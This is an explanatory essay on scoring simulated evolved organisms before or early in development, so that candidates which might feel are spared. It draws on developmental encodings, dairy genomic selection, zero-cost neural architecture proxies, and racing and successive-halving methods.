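The first sensor-to-motor connection appears at step 4. At step 3, a program can already count the sensors and muscles and check that they are in a sensible order, although no signal can pass between them yet. A designer willing to score inactive wiring could wait until step 4.

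Grammars for larger networks can delay the connections even longer. When a grammar produces a table of ones and zeros, as in the 2026 series, its intermediate symbols stand for whole blocks of the table, so no particular neurons are connected until the ones and zeros appear. But these stages are rather like the unpacking of a compressed file, and they also have no body.

Other encodings use a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows, instead of a string. A well-known program from 1994 used one to create virtual creatures made of rigid blocks, some of which evolved the ability to swim or walk. Each node in the genome described one block, its joint and the neurons inside it, and the arrows showed which block attached to which. A node could point to itself, so one description of a leg segment could produce a chain of them. Because the neurons belonged to the blocks, every new leg came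 with its own circuit, and no creature had a body without a nervous system. The program still screened the bodies, rejecting any creature with too many parts before testing how it moved.

### Encodings that grow cells

Frédéric Gruau's cellular encoding, from the 1990s, builds a network in almost the worst possible order for early evaluation. The genome is a tree of instructions for dividing cells and altering their connections. Growth begins with a single cell already joined to both the input and the output, so a path between them exists before the first division. In the textbook's example, eight steps turn this cell into a network that computes "exclusive or", responding only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Cutting the initial path wouldn't be a simple repair, because new cells get their connections from the cell that divided.

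Gene regulatory networks, in which the genome describes how genes switch one another on and off, usually start at an earlier stage of development. The textbook gives an example with two rules: a cell that contains protein A but not protein B makes protein C, and a cell that contains A and C makes B. A cell that starts with A makes C, then B, and then stops. In larger systems, some proteins guide the growth of nerve fibres and others act as receptors, and a connection forms where the two match. Nerve fibres can grow and connect only after cells exist and have switched on the right genes, so the designer has some room to evaluate the organism first. But even the two-rule system contains feedback, because B turns off the rule that made C. Someone who worries about sentience in anything that regulates its own internal state might want to set the threshold for evaluation earlier.

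Most of the growth in such a system may have little to do with neurons. Zhou (2026), in *Structure as Computation*, used gene rules from mouse data to simulate the growth of brain cortex from one stem cell. The simulation produced 5,000 cells, of which only 85 were mature neurons. Those 85 shared 200,400 connections, so a tissue with a low proportion of neurons can still have many connections.

Other systems simulate chemicals that spread through the embryo, an idea the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1952. If C is the list of chemical concentrations at one point, then

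∂C/∂t = F(C) + D∇²C

F(C) is the rate at which the chemicals make and destroy one another, and D∇²C is the rate at which they spread to or from neighbouring points. Together, these processes can turn an almost even mixture into spots or stripes.

MorphoNAS uses such patterns to grow neural networks. Its genome, which has 54 parameters when there are three chemicals, sets how the chemicals behave, the concentrations at which a cell divides or becomes a neuron, and how nerve fibres grow along chemical gradients. In an example from *MorphoNAS* (2025), the program grows ten neurons and 36 connections in 200 steps, and the first neuron is present at step 2. A rule that forbade all neurons would be needlessly strict. It would end the safe period after about 1% of development, even though an isolated neuron is not a plausible subject of experience and MorphoNAS sends no signals through the network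 until growth has finished.

Neural developmental programs, in which one neural network controls the growth of another, are a less clear case. *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs* (Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi, 2023) describes an evolved version that starts from either a single node or a minimal network that connects the inputs directly to the outputs. In each cycle of growth, the nodes pass lists of numbers to their neighbours enough times for information to cross the whole network. A small neural network, identical in every node, then determines which nodes produce new ones, and another sets the strength of each connection.

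During growth, signals pass back and forth between connected nodes long before the organism faces a task. These signals carry no sensory information, and the program sets every node's activity to zero before the task begins. If sentience requires feedback in sensory processing, this kind of growth is probably harmless. A designer who wanted to be surer could use fixed chemical rules to guide growth instead.

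Starting without connections may also hurt performance. Najarro and colleagues built a second version that learns its growth rules by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the rules to reduce error. They found that this version worked better when it started with every input connected to every output than when it grew from a single node. With four inputs and two outputs, the organism has eight sensor-to-motor connections before it grows.

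### Networks with no childhood

*Exploiting Regularity Without Development* (Stanley, 2006) proposed leaving out growth and using a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) instead. A CPPN is a formula, built from simple functions, that takes the coordinates of a point and returns what belongs there.

Stanley illustrates this with the body plan of an insect. The function f(x) = x distinguishes left from right. Feeding x into a bell curve that peaks at the midline gives two matching halves, and a sine wave along the body's length gives repeated segments. In a real embryo, early chemical gradients set up the main axes and later gradients build on them. In a CPPN, some functions take the outputs of others as inputs, and Stanley treats the order of the functions as a stand-in for the order of events in development. But the intermediate numbers in the calculation don't describe the insect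 at earlier stages of development.

HyperNEAT uses the same idea to wire up a nervous system. The designer places neurons at fixed positions. For every pair of neurons, the program gives the CPPN their coordinates (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂), and the CPPN returns the strength of the connection between the two neurons. A thousand neurons require a million of these queries. No query depends on the result of another, so the program can make them in any order or all at once, and the organism has no period of development before its nervous system forms.

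A later version, ES-HyperNEAT, also chooses the positions of the neurons. It repeatedly divides the available space into smaller squares and places neurons where the CPPN's output varies most. These steps only organise the calculation, although they look a little like growth. *Bio-Inspired Palette Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026) describes a newer version that evaluates everything at once and then filters the results.

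The designer can still score the complete wiring while it is inactive. Unlike with growth, the queries are independent, so a program could also calculate a random 10,000 of the million connection strengths and estimate how dense and how regular the adult's wiring would be without assembling the network.

### Three clocks

Calling a candidate "early" is ambiguous unless the measure of time is specified. Developmental time is the number of growth steps, learning time is the amount of experience that has changed the organism, and evaluation time is how long the program has been testing it.

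In a typical experiment, the simulated organism finishes developing before its evaluation begins. *Evolutionary robotics*, a review of the use of evolution to design robots, describes how the program first translates the genome into a robot or its controller, then puts the robot in its environment and lets it act. Shortening the evaluation therefore does not make the organism any less developed.

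The clocks for growth, behaviour and learning can start at very different times, as an experiment with MorphoNAS shows. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026) grew networks and then tested them on balancing a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 time steps. Connection strengths in MorphoNAS normally freeze when growth ends, so the networks never start learning. They added a rule that let the strengths change during the test. In one variant, they switched the rule on only at step 200, when they also made the pole ten times as heavy or doubled the strength of gravity. At that point a network had been sensing and acting for 200 steps but was only beginning to learn, while at step 200 of its growth it may not have received any signal at all.

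Learning makes it harder to judge a candidate beforehand. Of 50,000 networks that Medvid and colleagues grew from random genomes, 95.3% scored below 200 out of 500 without learning, and learning hardly helped them. It made a large difference to networks that were already fairly good. Among those scoring between 350 and 450, 93% improved with the best learning settings for each network, and the average gain of about 61 points was enough to bring most of them to the top group. But the best settings varied between networks, and badly chosen settings often made networks in the better groups worse. A designer could have used scores taken before learning to identify the hopeless networks, but those scores would have been much less useful for ranking the rest. Hopeless networks are probably also rarer in a population that has been evolving for some time than among random genomes.

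In Zhou's simulation, a score taken before learning would not have shown what the grown circuit could learn to do. The circuit recognised handwritten digits no better than chance at first, but was right about 90% of the time after one pass through the training images. Very simple classifiers do about as well on that task. The textbook describes the problem more generally: if a program measures fitness after learning, evolution tends to produce good starting points for learning, which often perform poorly until they have learned.

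Freezing every connection in a network does not necessarily stop it from learning from reward and harm. The textbook describes an experiment in which evolved networks ate items that were either all good or all bad in each trial, and received a "pleasure" or "pain" signal after each one. To do well, a network had to sample one item and then eat either all of the rest or none. Networks with fixed connections did this by keeping a record of the signal in their feedback loops, and they evolved the ability in about half as many generations as networks whose connections could change.

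In some systems, growth and neural activity overlap, which can remove the inactive stage. In *Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise*, Raghavan and Thomson (2019) grow a layered network from a single cell. Waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the first layer, and the second layer uses them to organise its connections, so the network has to be active to finish growing.

Plantec and colleagues go further, with a system that adds and removes connections throughout the organism's life. Some of their networks begin with no connections. Some also go through 100 steps of spontaneous activity in their sensory neurons before they receive any input from the environment. After that, rewards help to determine how the connections change. If a network begins with no connections, its first sensor-to-motor connection forms while it is already running. The last clearly inactive stage comes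 before the run begins, when almost everything that distinguishes one candidate from another is still in the genome.

### Building the body first

A designer can create a pre-neural stage by having the program grow each body fully, score it, discard the low scorers and give nervous systems only to the rest. The program can measure whether a body without neurons tips over, how far its joints turn, whether its legs reach the ground and how much drag it would have in water.

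The simulator, not the genome, should set the order, because mutations can change the timing in most developmental encodings. In the worm grammar, changing the rule "N becomes A" to "N becomes W" moves the first sensor-to-motor connection from step 4 to step 3. If the simulator applies no nerve-building rules until it has scored the body, no mutation can have this effect.

Building the body before the nervous system would be easy with some encodings. The 1994 virtual creatures had neurons inside every block, but a program could build the blocks from the same genome first and add the neurons later. Separating the two steps would be harder in a system where nerve cells help to shape the body as it grows. It would mean rewriting the rules of growth, and the organisms might turn out quite differently.

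The main drawback of body-first evaluation is that a body often can't be judged on its own. *Evolutionary robotics* compares a robot hand with 20 independently moving joints, which is very hard to control, to a gripper made from an elastic bag of grains, which has a single moving part and is easy to control. Selecting for the range of possible movements would favour the hand even if no controller in the population could use it, while selecting for simplicity would eliminate the hand even if a nervous system capable of using it was about to evolve. Body-first evaluation is therefore likely to work best for bodies that are bad under any controller, such as a walker whose legs don't reach the ground.

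Growing the whole body first may also lose a benefit of development. In experiments by the roboticist Josh Bongard, described in the same review, gradually increasing the body's complexity helped to evolve more robust behaviour. If the benefit comes from controlling simple bodies before complicated ones, an organism that gets its nervous system only after its body is complete will miss it.

Researchers who want to know how real animals evolved have a further reason to object to body-first simulations. An animal's nervous system forms while the rest of its body is still growing, and the two influence each other. A body-first simulation may produce good designs but would be a poor guide to that evolutionary history.

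The alternative is to grow the body and nervous system together but keep the nervous system inactive. The early score can then use much more information, because the whole wiring is available. However, this method can't use growth rules that depend on neural activity, including Raghavan and Thomson's. It also relies more heavily on the view that an inactive network can't feel, whereas almost any theory would imply that a body without neurons can't feel. A cautious designer could do both, first discarding obviously bad bodies and then scoring the inactive wiring of the rest.

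### Small changes with late effects

Suppose a mutation changes the last rule of the worm grammar from "A becomes W" to "A becomes A". The mutant embryo is identical to the normal one through step 3. At step 4, only the normal worm gets its connections, so the mutant will never respond to anything. No examination at step 3 could tell the two embryos apart, because an embryo contains evidence only of the rules that have already acted.

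Mutations in the earliest rules show up sooner, but catching them may do little good. If "E becomes HT" changes to "E becomes TT", the embryo is visibly wrong at step 1. It would have grown into four muscles in a row, with no sensor or neuron. Discarding it saves some computing but prevents no suffering. An organism that grows a working nervous system before it fails is more likely to have faults in rules that act late.

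Indirect encodings also amplify the effects of a mutation, because they reuse the same rule many times. Changing "G becomes M" to "G becomes S" turns both of the worm's muscles into sensors. In a larger organism, where ten rounds of doubling follow the altered rule, one changed symbol can affect 1,024 parts.

Chemical systems have thresholds, which can turn a slight difference into a large one. A small mutation in a MorphoNAS genome might raise a chemical's concentration in one cell from just below the level for division to just above it. The cell then divides, its descendants release chemicals of their own, and the pattern around them changes. Development can also absorb a disturbance, which biologists call canalisation, and two embryos that look different may then become nearly identical adults. A designer would need to know which effect is more common in their simulation before relying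 on a difference between embryos.

There is no general way to find out what a genome will grow into without running the growth step by step. Najarro and colleagues point out that even in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow very simple rules, the final state can be impossible to calculate directly. In MorphoNAS, this only adds computing time, because the same genome always produces the same network and the program can finish growing it without sending any signals through it. In Zhou's simulation, chance affects growth, and accuracy after training typically ranges from 89% to 94% even though the rules don't change. Even someone who understood the genome perfectly could predict only a range of possible adults in such a system.

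## Scoring a genome before anything grows

A designer can score a genome without knowing exactly what it will grow into. A program can check for some faults that make failure certain. For everything else, it can compare the genome with those of earlier organisms whose performance it has measured. Both methods use stored data, so they can run before the genome grows into an organism that could feel.

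### Ruling out bodies that cannot work

A viability filter rejects a genome if the resulting organism couldn't function at all. The 1994 program that evolved virtual creatures limited the number of parts and also checked for overlapping blocks. It ran the physics briefly to push the blocks apart, and discarded the creature if they still overlapped.

Counting the parts requires only the genome. If a node points to itself twice and can repeat ten times, it describes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 blocks, and a program can compute this sum without building any of them. Checking whether the parts overlap requires building the body, but not the nervous system.

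A filter should reject only creatures that are certain to fail. Rejecting every creature without a path from a sensor to a muscle would be too strict, because the 1994 creatures could have neurons that oscillated by themselves, and one of them might swim well by paddling in a steady rhythm without sensing anything. A safer rule would trace the connections back from the muscles and reject a creature only if none of the signals reaching them could ever change.

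Past failures can also inform a filter, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest in their remark about reliably lethal mutations. Cattle breeders can identify lethal variants without seeing the animals that died. Suppose one in twenty copies of a stretch of chromosome carries a particular variant. If the variant were harmless, about one calf in 400 would inherit two copies, or 250 in 100,000. If breeders test 100,000 live animals and find none with two copies, then two copies almost certainly kill the animal before anyone can test it. Animals with one copy can be healthy, so a filter that rejected every genome containing the variant would discard many good candidates.

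Viability filters alone can't discard 90% of a population when most of its creatures are viable. The 1994 program typically kept the best 60 of 300 creatures, and many of the other 240 presumably had workable bodies but were just slow. To discard the slow ones early, a program has to rank genomes that all look viable.

### How breeders score a calf

Dairy breeders have ranked genomes on a large scale since 2009. Bulls give no milk, so breeders used to wait until a bull's daughters were producing milk before they could judge him accurately. With genomic selection, they can score him from his DNA at birth or as an embryo.

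The method has two steps. Breeders first take animals whose performance they know and estimate the effect of each marker, a place in the genome where animals commonly differ. They then add up those effects for a new animal:

score = x₁b₁ + x₂b₂ + … + xₘbₘ

Here xⱼ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) that the animal has of one version of marker j, and bⱼ is the estimated effect of each copy. If three markers have effects of +100, −40 and +10 kg of milk, a calf with two, one and zero copies scores 160 kg.

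The first step is the difficult one, because there are usually more markers than animals with records. In *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps*, Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard (2001) simulated a population and tried to estimate about 50,000 effects at once. Ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, could not do it. When they kept only the biggest effects, they overestimated them, and the scores of the next generation had an accuracy of 0.32. Using all the effects and assuming that every segment of the genome contributes equally to the variation raised the accuracy to 0.73, although the assumption was far from true. Bayesian methods that let the contribution differ between segments reached 0.85.

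Accuracy here means the correlation between an animal's score and its true genetic value. It is not quite the predictive correlation r, because mature performance also depends on food, illness and luck. If those influences have nothing to do with the score, then

r = accuracy × √h²

where h² is the heritability, the share of the variation in performance that comes from genetic value. Khanal, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Genomic evaluation of residual feed intake in US Holstein cows*, scored cows for how efficiently they use feed. For cows without records of their own, the average reliability, which is the square of accuracy, was 30%. The heritability was 0.43. The accuracy was therefore about 0.55, and r about 0.36. A simulator could bring r closer to the accuracy by giving every organism the same surroundings.

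Feed efficiency is expensive to measure, so breeders have few records of it and can predict milk production much better. USDA's *Comparison of December 2008 genomic and traditional evaluations for young bulls*, which covers 7,326 Holsteins, reports an average reliability for milk of 70% with genomic data (an accuracy of 0.84) and 38% with the older method (0.62). The Bullvine, a trade publication, gives a typical range of 60% to 80% for milk, fat and protein in young bulls (accuracies of 0.77 to 0.89). Predictions are less reliable in small populations. *Single-step genomic BLUP (ssGBLUP) effectively models small cattle populations* reports reliabilities of 43% to 45% (an accuracy of about 0.66) for Israeli bulls that had no daughters with records.

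*Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022) reports that the annual gain in net merit, an index of an animal's lifetime profit, rose from $40 in the five years before 2010 to an average of $85 afterwards. Much of the increase came from shorter generations, since breeders no longer had to wait for a bull's daughters. Shortening generations matters less in a simulation if its organisms mature in seconds of computer time.

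Cattle may also be easier to score than simulated organisms. Adding up marker effects assumes that a gene has about the same effect regardless of the other genes. That assumption works fairly well for milk, but a growth program can easily violate it. In the worm grammar, changing what a nerve bud turns into has a large effect if the genome produces a nerve bud and none if it doesn't. Even in hens, *Response and inbreeding from a genomic selection experiment in layer chickens* found that scores were less accurate for most traits than simulations with purely additive genes had predicted.

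### How quickly a score goes out of date

Breeders estimate marker effects from the population they measured, and later generations differ from it. *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations* cites data from Hollifield and colleagues on commercial pigs, in which prediction accuracy fell by 19% for growth and 41% for fitness traits between the first and ninth generations after the last new records. If accuracy for fitness traits kept falling at the same proportional rate, it would halve in ten or eleven generations. A run of 2,000 generations would then need new records nearly 200 times to keep accuracy from falling below half its initial level.

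Without new records, selection can eventually become so inaccurate that breeders are selecting on noise and the population stops improving, as happened in the simulations in *Evaluating Methods of Updating Training Data in Long-Term Genomewide Selection*.

*Incorporating information of causal variants in genomic prediction* gives two reasons for the decline in accuracy. The candidates become more distant relatives of the measured animals, and the shuffling of chromosomes gradually separates markers from the genes they are used to track. A marker usually has no effect itself but lies near a gene that does. A simulator can avoid the second problem because it can read every gene directly. The same study tested how much this might help by adding the causal genes to the data. When those genes accounted for 80% of the genetic variance, accuracy declined more slowly with a method that modelled them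 separately from the other markers, but adding them did not slow the decline with three other methods.

New mutations are a more serious problem for simulated evolution. Almost all the variants in a calf's genome are already common in the herd, so breeders have measured their effects in other animals. In a program that breeds by mutation, a candidate may differ from its parent only by a change that no organism has ever had. The program then has no estimate of that change's effect, unless it can infer one from similar changes elsewhere in the genome.

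The dairy industry deals with the decline by collecting records continuously. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, which runs the American evaluations, lists three official evaluations for 2026 and a genomic one every month in its *Genetic Evaluation Schedules*. New records don't always prevent the decline. In a crop-breeding simulation, *Optimizing self-pollinated crop breeding employing genomic selection* found that accuracy fell to very low levels after 10 to 12 cycles even with updating, mainly because intense selection among close relatives had used up the genetic variation. In simulated evolution, mutation would replace some of that variation, but the effects of the new variants would be unknown.

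### Choosing among siblings

If a program breeds 1,000 candidates from 50 parents, each candidate has many siblings. An early score has to tell these siblings apart, because a score that only distinguished good families from bad ones would mostly repeat the program's earlier choice of parents.

Couples who screen embryos from in vitro fertilisation face the same problem. Polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants, can rank the embryos for traits such as height or the risk of a disease. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the top-scoring embryo would gain about 2.5 centimetres over the average embryo if selecting for height, or about 2.5 points if selecting for IQ. A more accurate score would increase the gain considerably, but adding more embryos would increase it only slowly. They also studied large families with adult children, and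 in most of them the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

Some of the same researchers later modelled disease risk and found that the benefit of screening depends heavily on how parents use the score (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021, *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*). Rejecting only the embryos with very high risk scores achieves little, whereas choosing the embryo with the lowest score can reduce the risk substantially if there are enough embryos. Similarly, a designer of simulations could expect a weak score that removes only the worst few candidates to change the population very little.

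More recent results are no more encouraging. In September 2026, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* used breast cancer scores to compare choosing an embryo by genetic risk with choosing one by the standard grading of embryo quality. The embryos chosen by the two methods typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking. According to the study, scores also work less well within families than in the general population, and nobody has fully tested them on embryos.

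Part of the difficulty is specific to humans. A couple may have five embryos, and finding out how they turned out would take decades. A simulator can produce thousands of siblings, with results the same day. But siblings differ less than unrelated individuals in a simulation too, so the score has less variation to predict.

### Scoring an untrained network

Some organisms are born with a neural network that still has almost everything to learn. A program can try to score that network itself. Engineers do this in neural architecture search, the search for good neural network layouts. Training every candidate would take too long, so they use zero-cost proxies, which are scores that a program calculates from an untrained network in a fraction of a second, usually from its response to one small batch of data.

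A proxy called NASWOT rewards a network for responding differently to different inputs. Each unit in the network is either on or off for a given input, so every input produces a pattern of ones and zeros. If the network has N units, the program fills in a table K whose entry for inputs i and j is N minus the number of units that differ between the two patterns. Then

score = log |det K|

With ten units and two inputs, the determinant is 100 − (10 − d)², where d is the number of units that differ. If both inputs produce the same pattern, the determinant is 0 and the score is minus infinity. The determinant is 75 if five units differ and 100 if all ten do. The idea is that a network that responds the same way to two inputs before training will be harder to train to respond to them differently.

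Researchers test proxies on benchmarks of already trained networks. They usually report Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if the proxy puts the networks in the right order, 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one, and −1 if its order is exactly reversed. They also compare each proxy with two trivial scores, the number of parameters (adjustable connection strengths) in the network and the number of arithmetic operations needed to run it.

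The first column of figures below comes from *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ranked all 15,625 networks in the NAS-Bench-201 benchmark by how well they classify small images. The second comes from *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022), which used 100 networks drawn at random from another collection, FBNet.

| Score | ρ on NAS-Bench-201 | ρ on FBNet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of operations | 0.753 | 0.648 |
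| Synflow | 0.769 | 0.495 |
| SNIP | 0.614 | 0.510 |
| GradNorm | 0.483 | 0.428 |
| Fisher | 0.444 | 0.257 |
| GraSP | 0.450 | −0.262 |

On the first benchmark, only Synflow beats the operation count, and it does so narrowly. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that Synflow is close to a smoothed parameter count. NASWOT gets 0.742 on the first benchmark, slightly less than counting parameters (0.753). On FBNet, none of the proxies beats the operation count, and choosing by GraSP would be worse than choosing at random.

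Newer methods do better by combining proxies. Yang and colleagues merged the rankings from five signals, including the parameter count, and reached 0.938 on NAS-Bench-201. But on a benchmark where the networks differ only in width, the combination reached 0.747, compared with 0.824 for the parameter count alone. They conclude that zero-cost ranking has "saturated" and that no single proxy reliably beats the trivial scores on both kinds of benchmark.

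A higher correlation doesn't always lead to a better choice. When Yang and colleagues used their combined score to pick a network from samples of 3,000, the chosen networks classified 93.52% of the images correctly on average, compared with 93.71% when picking by parameter count. A correlation across a whole benchmark depends heavily on how well the score separates terrible networks from decent ones, and an evolving population contains fewer terrible networks as it improves. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, therefore also measures correlations within the top 5% of networks.

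There are other reasons to doubt that these results would carry over to simulated organisms. Evolved nervous systems often contain feedback loops, and the combined score did poorly on a benchmark of language networks with such loops (recurrent networks). Proxies also typically start from random connection strengths, so if an organism inherits its own, they ignore much of what might make it better than its siblings.

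Most proxies also require signals to pass through the network, so they would be ruled out for an organism's nervous system under a strict sentience gate. The designer could still count parameters and measure the wiring in other ways. Simple counts perform well, so the designer might lose little by relying on these measures.

### The mature lives that calibration needs

A filter based on geometry needs no data, because overlapping blocks are impossible in any generation. Genomic scores do need data, because breeders estimate marker effects from animals that grew up. Zero-cost proxies also depend on earlier training. Anyone can count a network's parameters without training it, but researchers know how well the count predicts performance only because somebody trained the networks in the benchmarks. With a new kind of organism, a designer would not know whether to prefer larger networks until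 some of the organisms had matured.

Yang and colleagues found a partial way around this. Their program checks whether the proxies agree and drops any that clearly contradicts the rest. On one benchmark it dropped a proxy whose ranking correlated at −0.41 with the consensus, and the accuracy data confirmed that dropping it was right. But the check can't detect an error that most of the proxies share. On the benchmark of networks that differ in width, all five proxies agreed well enough to pass, yet their combined score still did worse than the parameter count.

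A correction that trained about 6.4% of the networks for roughly 15% of the usual time raised the correlation from 0.747 to 0.894. It used about 1% of the training needed to train every network fully. In a population of 1,000 organisms, the equivalent would be letting 64 live and learn for a while. Whether that is harmless depends on what the organisms can already feel.

It's hard to estimate how many organisms would have to live full lives to build a genome score. The crop simulation study recommends adding more than 768 newly measured individuals in every cycle. If simulated organisms were similar, a program with 1,000 candidates would have to grow over three quarters of them, and early evaluation would prevent few lives. But the number of records needed depends mainly on how many genes matter and how they interact, and much less on how many candidates there are to score. Genome scoring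 is therefore much more attractive for large populations, since 768 would be under 1% of 100,000 candidates.

Once a run is under way, the surviving high scorers supply many of the records without the program having to simulate additional lives. The beginning is harder because there is no score yet, so the program has to grow candidates more or less at random. A designer might borrow records from an earlier run, but two runs may evolve quite different genomes. Training a model to predict whole lives without simulating them wouldn't avoid the problem either, because the model would have to learn from lives already simulated.

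A run that starts with organisms too simple to feel could collect its first records without hurting anyone. But those records would be out of date long before the organisms' descendants had brains complex enough to cause concern. By then the designer would need new records from organisms that might suffer.

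## Stopping an evaluation partway

A program can start testing every candidate and stop the ones that do badly, instead of predicting each candidate's performance from its genome. Early evaluation can borrow a lot from engineers' methods for this, but the methods need changes because most of them start with a fully built candidate.

### Racing

A controller's score can vary between test episodes, for instance because it starts from a different position, so programs often average several episodes per controller. Giving every controller the same number of episodes is wasteful, since a few are usually enough to recognise a terrible controller.

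A race gives extra episodes only to candidates whose rank is still in doubt. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, used races to choose the parents in each generation. To pick the best two of six candidates, the program does the following:

1. Test every candidate once and mark it as undecided.
2. Test each undecided candidate again, then calculate its average score and a margin of error.
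3. Select a candidate if the bottom of its range is above the top of the range for at least four others.
4. Discard a candidate if the top of its range is below the bottom of the range for at least two others.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there are two winners or the race reaches its limit.

The margin of error can come from Hoeffding's inequality. If all possible scores lie within a range of width R, then after t episodes the average is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

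R × √(ln(2/δ) / 2t)

of the candidate's true average. With scores from 0 to 100 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 43 points after 10 episodes and 14 after 100. The Bernstein version also uses the observed standard deviation, σ:

σ × √(2 ln(3/δ) / t) + 3R ln(3/δ) / t

It is better for candidates that perform consistently, but only after many episodes. If σ is 10 points, the Bernstein margin is 29 after 50 episodes, compared with 19 for Hoeffding. After 200 episodes it is 8, compared with 10. (A real race needs wider margins than these, because it makes many comparisons and all of them have to be right.)

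Heidrich-Meisner and Igel tested both kinds of race on a weak car that has to get out of a valley and on a jointed swimmer. Races sped up learning on both tasks and made the search less sensitive to its settings. On the simpler car task, the algorithm with either kind of race succeeded in more than 80% of trials at all nine settings tried, compared with 18 of 32 settings without races. With a longer, four-part swimmer, the races helped at first but then performed poorly, presumably because they allowed up to 50 episodes per candidate, which made each generation slow.

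With five candidates and 95% confidence, a Hoeffding race can separate two candidates after 50 episodes only if their averages differ by at least about 60% of the possible range. If the race ends undecided, the program uses the plain averages instead.

If the swimmers could feel, a race would spare the worst performers many episodes. But every swimmer would still go through at least two, and those close to the cutoff would go through the most.

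### Successive halving

While a race decides how many episodes each candidate gets, successive halving cuts a single long run short. *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced it for finding the best of several options with random payoffs. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applied it to choosing hyperparameters, the settings of a learning program, such as how much it adjusts after each error.

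The program trains every candidate briefly, discards the worse half, and trains the rest for longer. It repeats this until one candidate remains. With 64 candidates and a budget of 384 units of training, the rounds look like this:

| Round | Candidates | Extra units each | Units each so far | Units used in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 3 | 64 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 7 | 64 |
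| 4 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 64 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 31 | 64 |
| 6 | 2 | 32 | 63 | 64 |

Training all 64 candidates for 63 units would take 4,032 units, so halving uses less than a tenth of the computing.

Halving reduces the training needed by a larger factor when there are more candidates. A program can safely tell a candidate from the best one once each one's current result differs from its final result by less than half the gap between the two final results. If every candidate gets the same training, they all need as much as the hardest comparison requires. Halving needs roughly the average amount per candidate, multiplied by the number of rounds. In an example from Jamieson and Talwalkar, where the final results of n candidates are evenly spaced, the total training needed with equal training and with halving is in a ratio of about n² to 4n log₂ n. For 1,000 candidates, halving needs about 1/25 as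 much training.

In a talk of the same title, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2026) summed up the idea behind the method as "Bad configurations look bad early." They also warned that a program that discards candidates too soon may eliminate the best one before it stands out.

### How a slow starter loses

Suppose 40 of the 64 candidates learn fast but have limited potential, and each scores 60t/(t + 1) after t units. One slow starter scores 90t/(t + 8), and the other 23 never do well.

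| Units of training | Fast learner | Slow starter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 45.0 | 24.5 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 42.0 |
| 13 | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| 15 | 56.3 | 58.7 |
| 63 | 59.1 | 79.9 |

After one unit, the slow starter is behind all 40 fast learners, and only 32 candidates survive the first round, so the program discards it. It would have overtaken them at unit 13 and won by more than 20 points.

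The program could have found it by training all 64 candidates for 15 units, keeping the best four and halving from there. That takes 1,088 units, nearly three times as many as before, and nobody would know in advance that 15 units were enough. As Jamieson and Talwalkar point out, a learning curve can rise arbitrarily slowly, so any candidate stopped early might have been the best one. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that halving works well only if the rankings at different checkpoints are highly correlated.

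Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025), in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, tested whether predicting the rest of each curve improves halving. They simulated halving on sets of 256 networks that predict clicks on advertisements, ranking them by either current or predicted final performance. The predictions were fairly good, but the model had to learn from 8 to 64 complete training runs, and keeping more finalists was a more efficient use of that computing. When halving by current performance kept 32 or more finalists instead of one, the best candidate was among them in all 100 trials.

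For simulated organisms, those complete runs would be complete lives, and so would the runs of the extra finalists.

### Hyperband

Hyperband, from Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, deals with slow starters by hedging. It runs successive halving several times, with different starting points. In their example, the longest possible run is 81 units and each round keeps the best third:

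| Candidates at the start | Units before the first cut |
|---|---|
| 81 | 1 |
| 27 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 27 |
| 5 | 81 (no early cut) |

A candidate that improves slowly at first may survive if it happens to be in a group that trains candidates longer before dropping any. However, the program spends much of its computing on those groups even when early results are reliable. In one test on image recognition, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as training randomly chosen candidates to the end, but the most aggressive schedule, which drops candidates earliest, did better still when used alone. In another test, with a small network that reads handwritten digits, the second most aggressive schedule was best and Hyperband came close.

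Hyperband draws its candidates at random, without using the results of earlier ones. *DEHB* (2021) therefore combines it with an evolutionary algorithm. This makes DEHB more similar to simulated evolution than Hyperband is, but its first checkpoint still comes after training has begun.

### Generalized Early Stopping

Halving requires the program to pause candidates, compare them and resume the survivors. This is difficult with a physical robot, which can't return to the middle of an earlier trial, and saving a simulation's state isn't always easy either. The method in *Generalized Early Stopping in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (Arza, Le Goff and Hart, 2023) tests candidates one after another and never resumes a stopped one.

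The program records how the score of the best candidate so far rose or fell during its test. It stops a new candidate at step t if

max{f(t), f(t − g)} < min{b(t), b(t − g)}

where f is the new candidate's score, b is the best candidate's score at the same point in its own test, and g is a grace period during which the program stops nobody. If scores can only rise, this simplifies to f(t) < b(t − g). The program then stops a candidate when it falls behind where the best one was g steps earlier.

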